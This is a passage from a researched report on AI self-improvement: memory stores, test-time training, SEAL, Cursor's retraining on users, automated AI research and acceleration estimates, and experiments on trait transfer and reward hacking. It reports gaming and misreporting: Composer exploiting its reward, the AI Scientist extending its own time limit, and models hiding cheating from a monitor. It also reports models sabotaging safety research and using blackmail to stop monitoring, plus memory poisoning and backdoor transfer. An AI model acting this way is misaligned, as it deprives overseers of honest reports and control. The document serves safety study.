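Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for companies that build agents on Claude, keeps an agent's memory as text files, which the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. A memory store can hold up to 2,000 files. In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful methods. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, dreaming reads an existing store and up to 100 sessions and builds a new, reorganised store,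 leaving the original intact. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can review the changes first or let dreaming update the memory automatically, in which case nobody has to approve what the agent learns.

### Test-time training

Test-time training changes a model's weights during use, in response to the current task or session. One version works on ARC, a benchmark of puzzles about coloured grids, each with a few solved examples. A program rotates, flips and otherwise varies the examples to make a small training set, then trains the model on it before the model attempts the puzzle. The change is temporary. It is often stored as an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to the original weights, so removing the adapter restores the original model.

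A developer can test the model and the adaptation procedure before release, but not every adapted model, because each depends on a user's task. A bad update affects only one task or session if the program discards the adapter afterwards, but if the program keeps the adapter, the next user gets a model already changed by earlier use.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own updates

People usually choose the examples and settings for test-time training. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to make these choices. Their method, SEAL, has the model write a "self-edit", which may contain training examples, instructions for the update, or both. For learning facts from a passage, it works as follows:

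1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. This list is the self-edit.
2. The program trains the model on the self-edit, changing its weights from θ to θ′.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and a grader compares its answers with known ones.
4. The program returns to θ and trains that model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

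In the basic version, a self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the update improved the model's answers and 0 if it did not. The program can then train on the successful attempts, as in STaR. For passages, Zweiger and colleagues kept only the best of five self-edits. The rewards go out of date, because a self-edit that helps one version of the model may not help the next.

The search takes a lot of compute. A round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three trials per self-edit requires 750 small training runs, which took about six hours on two high-end GPUs. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

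| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 is negligible when the model learns a single passage, but 4.4 points when it learns all the passages together. Since the outer loop makes the model better at writing its own updates, SEAL is a limited example of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, and the model could not change the questions, the known answers or the grader.

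In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter model chose how to vary the examples for ARC puzzles and how long to train on them. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. Without any weight update, the model solved none of the puzzles. The test used only eight puzzles, however, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that the model could solve with good settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

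Models updated with SEAL also lose earlier knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on a series of passages and, after each update, retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on them declined gradually but did not collapse completely. The reward was based only on the newest passage, so it did not measure forgetting or safety. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising updates that damage earlier abilities.

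### A product that retrains on its users

SEAL is a research method, but at least one product makes lasting weight updates from ordinary use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions, such as whether they keep its edits. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the model, converts the reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It releases the new checkpoint if automatic tests show no significant decline. Cursor can release a checkpoint as often as every five hours.

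Composer learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than simulated tasks do. That is plausible for faults that annoy users, but a user may be pleased with an edit without noticing that it bypasses a security check.

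### One release, many systems

In all these products, the system in use soon differs from the one the developer tested. With Composer, this is mainly because newer checkpoints soon replace the tested one. If a thorough safety assessment took two weeks, Cursor could release as many as 67 newer checkpoints before the assessment was finished.

Stored memories also make copies differ from one another. Copilot's memories of a repository stay within that repository, and a company using Managed Agents can give each customer a separate store. Two copies with the same weights and instructions may therefore respond differently to the same request. Gong and colleagues give the example of an agent that is repeatedly rewarded for trusting a familiar colleague. It may start to treat familiarity as permission, although the colleague's formal permissions have not changed. A copy that worked with other people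 might never learn to do this.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 500 copies, and each has a 1% chance per month of saving a lasting unsafe lesson. After a year, about 57 copies, or 11%, will have at least one. An assessor who tests one copy at random has an 89% chance of picking an unaffected one. Testing 20 copies gives a 91% chance of including an affected one, but the tests must also trigger the lesson. In a system like Voyager, a stored skill has no effect unless the task resembles its description.

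If all 500 copies read the same memory store, they diverge less than they would with separate stores, but one bad entry can affect all of them at once.

### Deletion and rollback

The table shows how to undo each of these changes.

| Change | Who is affected | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot memory of a repository | People who use Copilot Memory on that repository | Delete the entry |
| File in a Claude memory store | Every session that uses the store | Delete the file or restore an earlier version |
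| Test-time training | One task or session | Discard the temporary weights |
| SEAL update | Everyone who uses the updated model | Restore an earlier checkpoint |
| Composer update | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Restore an earlier checkpoint |

Suppose a model has made 30 lasting weight updates, and it learned something harmful from the 12th. Restoring the checkpoint from before that update also removes the 18 that followed. The developer could apply those 18 again, but if the affected model wrote the training examples for them, the examples may contain the same fault.

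Deleting a text memory can leave behind whatever the agent derived from it, as with the copied recipes in the coding agent's skill library. Restoring the whole store to an earlier date removes the derived entries too, but also everything useful the agent has learned since. Gong and colleagues propose tracing how many later skills and systems a faulty entry reached, and through how many steps. They warn against counting a later skill or system as unaffected when nobody has tested it.

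### How memory becomes contaminated

An attack can add false or harmful material to an agent's memory if the agent reads a web page or document containing hostile instructions and saves some of them. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that later sessions then read this content as trusted memory, and recommends read-only access for any store that the agent does not need to change. A test that starts with an empty memory will not detect an attack carried over in saved memory.

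Contamination also happens without an attacker, as when the coding agent saved its workaround without mentioning that it had been refused permission. Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark, EAL-Bench, that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. Even accurate memories can change behaviour. In later experiments, some agents refused fewer harmful requests as their memories accumulated.

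### Provenance, expiry and retesting

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a provenance log that shows which agent and session produced each memory. The log helps developers find related entries, but does not show whether a memory is true. Copilot's citations do let an agent check a memory, by comparing it with the code. GitHub tested this by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every test case, the agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories.

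This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, but it comes from the company's own test and covers claims that an agent can check against code. If an agent remembers that "the owner allows changes without review", there may be no code that contradicts it. Gong and colleagues describe MemTX, a research system that separates saving a memory from accepting it as true and records which other entries depend on it. These records would make it easier to find what an agent derived from a false entry.

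Expiry can limit how long an unnoticed error lasts. GitHub deletes a Copilot memory after 28 days without use, but the timer may restart whenever an agent successfully checks and uses the memory. A harmful memory that keeps passing the check and being used could therefore stay indefinitely. GitHub's tests measured the citation checks and the overall benefit of memory, but did not isolate the effect of expiry.

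Periodic retesting can catch changes that the other measures miss. Cursor's automatic tests show that a company can test every checkpoint even when it releases several a day, though the tests it describes check for declines in performance. Monitoring during use revealed the drop in Composer's edits.

Gong and colleagues propose comparing a copy that continues to learn with a frozen copy that started from the same state:

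Γ = E[g(learning copy) − g(frozen copy)]

Here g is a safety measure, such as the share of actions that break a rule, and E is the average over repeated runs. If the learning copy breaks rules in 4% of its actions and the frozen copy in 1%, learning has added three percentage points. Giving both copies the same tasks isolates the effect of learning. If each copy continues its own work instead, the comparison also includes how a changed agent affects the situations it meets next, but the cause of any difference is harder to identify.

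## From 2024: AI systems that carry out AI research

An automated research system proposes an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiments and judges the results. The idea can concern any part of an AI system, so one project may search for an architecture, generate training data and rewrite a scaffold. Chen and colleagues count 139 papers in this area, including work on program search such as AlphaEvolve, and 76% of them appeared in 2026. AI companies have also given agents much of their everyday development work, and most of the strongest recent evidence comes from that work.

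### From an idea to a paper

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in August 2024, was one of the first systems to cover the whole process. People gave it a small working program, such as code for training a language model, and it went through five steps:

1. A language model proposes changes to the program and rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility. It also searches a database of papers and drops ideas that look too familiar.
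2. A coding agent edits the program to carry out the experiment.
3. The system runs the program, sends any error messages back to the agent, and uses the results to plan the next run.
4. The model writes a paper with charts and references.
5. Another model scores the paper, following a conference's instructions to reviewers.

Sakana AI estimated that its AI Scientist system could produce a paper for about $15. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the system in 2025, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and it often labelled established ideas as new.

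The second version, from 2025, needs no starting program. It organises its experiments as a tree, where each branch is a version of the code with its results, and extends the branches that look promising. Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do.

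Judging is the hardest step to automate. An experiment produces a number, but no fixed rule determines whether that number supports the paper's claim. Chen and colleagues observe that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. Better evaluators could help a system check whether a line of research has succeeded, but they would not help it decide which questions are worth evaluating.

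### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives internal figures on how much of the company's development work Claude does, and how well.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
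| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speedup of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Next research step better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

The first two rows are measured in lines of code, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

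The training-program test is more controlled. Anthropic gives every new model the same code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Claude's 52-fold speedup does not mean it can speed up the training of a large model by that much. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same.

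The test in the last row shows progress between models, but it does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggested next step was better than the researcher's. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judging copy rated Claude's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

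### Closing a supervision gap

In April 2026 Anthropic also published a project in which agents did almost all of the research. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that a method closes:

recovered share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

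The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, closing 23% of the gap would give 64.6%, and closing 97% would give 79.4%.

Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments they had designed themselves, and shared findings with one another. However, they worked far longer than the two researchers, who together would have worked about 80 hours in an ordinary week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those in Anthropic's products. The project shows that agents can search hard for a method that scores well on a fixed research problem,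 which is most of what AIDE² does for engineering tasks.

By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

### OpenAI's index and AI4AI-Bench

OpenAI introduced a self-improvement index with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up GPU kernels, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%.

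OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score is therefore not a pass rate, and 57.9% does not mean that a model is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement. The rise of 16.2 points could come from broad progress or from one heavily weighted task. In September OpenAI announced a "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

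AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can improve the way models learn. Huxiu reports that most agents changed only the parts around the core learning algorithm. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude is better at carrying out research than at choosing its direction.

Newer models still fall short on some ordinary work. In a November 2026 test, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its index of general capabilities.

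### Is AI progress getting faster?

Agents could write most of a company's code without making its models improve any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

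METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

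The answer is sensitive to where the analyst places the change in trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of Anthropic's earlier estimates, both from the same data:

| Change in trend placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The later starting point leaves few models after the break, so the large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview largely determines the slope. Including more models reduces this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump and no lasting change in speed. That reading is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

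### Can research labour replace computing power?

Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on economics. Research needs labour, which AI can supply in growing amounts, and computing power for experiments, which takes longer to build. Economists describe how far one can replace the other with a production function such as

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, L is labour, C is computing power for experiments and σ = 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the whole. The table shows how much research output grows if labour grows and computing power stays the same.

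| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, complements | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 times |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| σ = 2, substitutes | 4.3 times | 30 times |

With complements, output in this example can never quite double, however many AI researchers a company runs.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that labour and computing power were strong substitutes with one version of their model and strong complements with the other. The first version measures experimental input by computing power itself, which became cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher. The second measures it by the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of the best current models. If a company has 100 times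 as much computing power but its largest models also need 100 times as much, it can run no more of these experiments than before.

The disagreement is therefore about whether results on small models reliably predict results on large ones. If they do, thousands of AI researchers can make progress with small experiments instead of waiting for large training runs. The evidence so far is mixed. Architectures that did best in searches on small models often kept only part of their lead at larger sizes, and Anthropic's supervision result did not transfer cleanly. But researchers could get better at designing small experiments whose results transfer, and AI might help them.

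### How much faster must researchers work?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate the speed of Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If each contributed half of past progress and the growth of training runs has not changed, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

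Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and σ is 1, so output grows with the square root of labour. To double or triple output, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speedup needed today is higher than at the start. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

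Other estimates of the labour speedup needed to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times and reads another group's forecasting model as implying about eight. Anthropic had suggested roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which would mean about 40. If overall progress rises as a power of labour, researchers who work ten times as fast would multiply progress by about 2.7 on the estimate of five, 2.2 on the estimate of eight and 1.5 on the estimate of 40. Part of the dispute over whether AI research is accelerating is therefore about how much faster labour speeds up overall progress, which better surveys of staff productivity would not settle.

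Some steps may not speed up at all. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the unaccelerated parts of a process limit how much the whole process can speed up. If AI makes 80% of a project's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 28% of its original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would be only five times faster. Anthropic has already found that human code review delays the code its agents write. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

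### Faster research and recursive self-improvement

On 30 November 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer*, which uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI. The primer says that "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation, with no need for human intervention. Companies use this second term less consistently, and some apply it to any case in which AI helps to improve a model.

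Fully automating research is also different from accelerating it. If AI doubles the speed of research and its contribution then stays constant, three years of work produce as much progress as six years at the old rate. If each year's better models also make research 50% faster than the year before, the three years produce 2, 3 and 4.5 years' worth of progress, or 9.5 in total. Only the second case is recursive in the strict sense, and it could occur while people still choose every research direction.

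A measured doubling of speed is consistent with both cases, but Cotra points out that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate, which favours some feedback. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. A more direct test would give two generations of models the same research budget and compare the models each produces. The hyperagents experiment made a similar comparison with scaffolds, and AIDE²'s ignition test was too small to be conclusive. In September, Huxiu still found too little public evidence that improved systems are better at producing the next improvement.

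### Assessing the new model

Automated research usually produces a new model, which needs a new safety assessment, as any new checkpoint does. But the assessors may know less about how this model was made. One agent may have designed its architecture, another its loss function, and a third the filter on its training data, and an earlier model may have written much of that data.

Testing components separately can miss faults that arise when they are combined. Suppose one agent adopts the DiscoPOP loss function, and another agent, tuning the training for speed, later lowers β from 0.05, the value used in DiscoPOP's search, to 0.01. Each change may have passed its own test, but together they recreate the conditions that produced the mostly negative film reviews. The developer's record of each component therefore needs to include its test conditions.

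The assessment can also stop applying before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An agent that runs experiments inside a company has access to code and computing power long before customers can use it. In a small example of the problem, when an experiment reached its time limit, the first AI Scientist edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

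### Tests written by the system under test

Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, so it may well have written part of the code that tests Claude. It already judges its own work in several places. The 76% success rate for Claude's coding sessions is based on a Claude judge's decisions about which sessions succeeded, and an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code.

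Such reviews are useful. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. But how much assurance a review adds depends on whether the reviewer misses the same faults as the model that wrote the change. Suppose each overlooks 10% of the faults in a change. If their oversights are independent, only 1% of the faults get through. If the reviewer is the same model and overlooks the same faults, 10% get through and the review has added nothing. Real cases lie between the two.

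A model that writes the tests for its successor decides what those tests look for. It may leave out a kind of failure that it does not recognise, or write tests too similar to examples in the successor's training data. A model with a goal of its own could weaken the tests on purpose. In all three cases the new model gets a good result, and the result alone does not show which one occurred.

Developers can check the AI-written tests by planting known faults. For instance, they could train a model to ignore permission checks under certain conditions and see whether the tests detect this behavior. They can also keep some tests hidden from every model involved, as they can with agents that rewrite their scaffolds.

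Outside assessors help for the same reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The terms of such arrangements matter. METR's staff, for example, did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could redact what they published.

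### When research outpaces assessment

An assessment takes time, and the faster research moves, the more outdated the assessment is when it is finished. If progress has doubled in speed, as much progress happened during METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic as would previously have happened in 22. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, though it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date.

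As models improve, existing tests also become less able to measure what they can do. METR reported only that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because longer tasks were near the limit of what its test set could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives as much emphasis to the growing difficulty of measurement as to the growth in capability. AISI adds that faster research could outpace the development and testing of safety measures, so a developer might know about a risk but have no tested remedy for it.

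### Faults that pass between generations

AISI also notes that each generation shapes the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. A model can influence its successor through the data it writes, the answers it selects, the code it changes and the experiments it recommends. A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let fₙ be the rate of some unwanted behaviour in generation n:

fₙ₊₁ = r fₙ + e

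Here e is the amount of new behaviour that arises in each generation, and r is how strongly the old behaviour carries over. If e is one percentage point and r is 0.5, the rate levels off at 2%. If r is 1.2, the rate reaches about 26% after ten generations, although no single increase looks dramatic.

Nobody has measured r for a line of frontier models, and it probably differs from one behaviour to another. Independent tests, fresh human data and deliberate corrections lower it, while judges that share a model's bias raise it, as happened with the self-rewarding models whose answers grew longer in each round. Anthropic thinks its models might become good enough to find and fix their successors' faults, but also that today's rare misbehaviour might compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

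### Automating safety research

The same automation could speed up safety research. Anthropic's supervision project was itself safety research, and its computing cost was about $22 per hour of agent work. Agents can also do slow work that people put off. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Agents could similarly search training data for faults or attack a new model in thousands of ways. According to ABC News, OpenAI also expects recursive self-improvement to help with alignment, but says this does not make rapid self-improvement a goal worth pursuing.

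How much safety research gains from automation depends on how well its results can be evaluated. The supervision agents could try many ideas because every attempt produced a score between a known floor and ceiling. There is no such score for whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation they have not thought of. Agents could run many more experiments on that question, but people would still have to decide what the results mean. Other sciences already show this pattern. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI's output.

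Capability research has more ready-made scores than safety research, so automation may speed it up more unless developers deliberately favour safety research. Huxiu reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly for long. A company can assign more of its agents and computing power to those problems. Outsiders could see whether it did if Anthropic's proposed reports on computing power listed safety research separately.

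## 2025–2026: experiments on whether safety survives self-improvement

Much of the case for retesting self-improving systems rests on reasoning about what could go wrong, or on single incidents such as the agent that deleted the markers used to check it. From 2025, researchers measured the problem more directly by testing a system's safety, changing one of its parts through self-improvement or something close to it, and testing again. A fault can reach the next version, or another agent, through training data, rewards, memories, tools, workflows or shared work.

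### A trait carried by numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with small open models:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love a certain animal.
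2. With that instruction in place, it continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keeps 10,000 of the rest.
4. The program trains a student on these answers. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
5. The student answers 50 test prompts, 100 times each.

In one set-up, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards.

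Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change, δ, to the starting weights θ₀. If f(θ) is the model's output on the number prompts, the teacher's output is about f(θ₀) + Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at θ₀. The student starts at θ₀, and its first training step reduces the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step points in the direction JᵀJδ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

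δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A small step therefore never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee does not extend to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect inside the model. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. As students trained on the numbers, their activations lined up more and more with the vector for the teacher's trait, which did not happen in students trained on neutral numbers.

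Early experiments found no transfer between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models that differ in one respect at a time. They measured how likely the student was to name the teacher's animal, compared with control students trained on neutral numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
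|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger when the student learns from the teacher's numbers. The difference was less clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, as in self-distillation. In that case, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage among the smallest models. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfers between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's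 language.

Tang and colleagues also traced part of the signal to how often the teacher used each number. Artificial sequences that matched only these frequencies, with the numbers in random order, kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in one model family but only 5% to 36% in another.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It was strongest when they trained the student through an adapter of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) did get transfer when training all the weights, so the effect is not limited to adapters. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the instruction that opened the conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instruction did so in only 12.9% without it. This sensitivity is a reason for assessors to test more, because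 a trait that doesn't appear under one opening instruction may appear under another.

A tendency to cheat, like a preference for an animal, can pass from teacher to student through number sequences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at chess against a program it could not beat fairly, for instance by overwriting the board position. They then trained three students on 100,000 of the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training and at most 7.3% for students of teachers not steered to cheat. Each student played 64 games, so the uncertainty is about six percentage points per student, far less than the gap.

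A second teacher had a backdoor, a hidden rule that a trigger activates. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students' training data contained no names or French, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on no other prompts. The students in both experiments learned from the teacher's word probabilities. Students trained only on the teacher's text also picked up the backdoor, but it was weaker and needed 50 times as much data. A letter-counting skill did not transfer to a different base model.

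In self-training methods such as STaR and self-distillation, the teacher and student usually start from the same model. Filtering the text for harmful content would not remove a trait of this kind, so the developer has to test the student and record which model wrote its data. Dubiński and colleagues did not establish how much such transfer matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

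### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and feign agreement with its training. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow fault.

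The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the misbehaviour does not spread to other situations. The idea is that the model cheats because the instruction allows it, so the training has less effect on its behaviour elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems whose tests expected wrong answers, so honest code could not pass. The model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by printing the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at both tricks. Afterwards they averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, eight of them from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from staged scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to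 stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on this scale. Those also given the inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never cheated. An earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the prompt, so its effect may depend on the model or the details of training.

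Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the training prompts. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to prepare a model by first training it on 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. In interviews the model endorsed this view, even when a questioner argued against it. After the same reinforcement learning, however, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without them. Some of the misbehaviour, mainly in the blackmail scenario, existed before the reinforcement learning, but the result held without that scenario. An assessor who relied on the model's stated opinions would have expected an improvement.

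Punishing a model for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

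Penalising only a model's final actions can also teach it to conceal reward hacking. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which this happened, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

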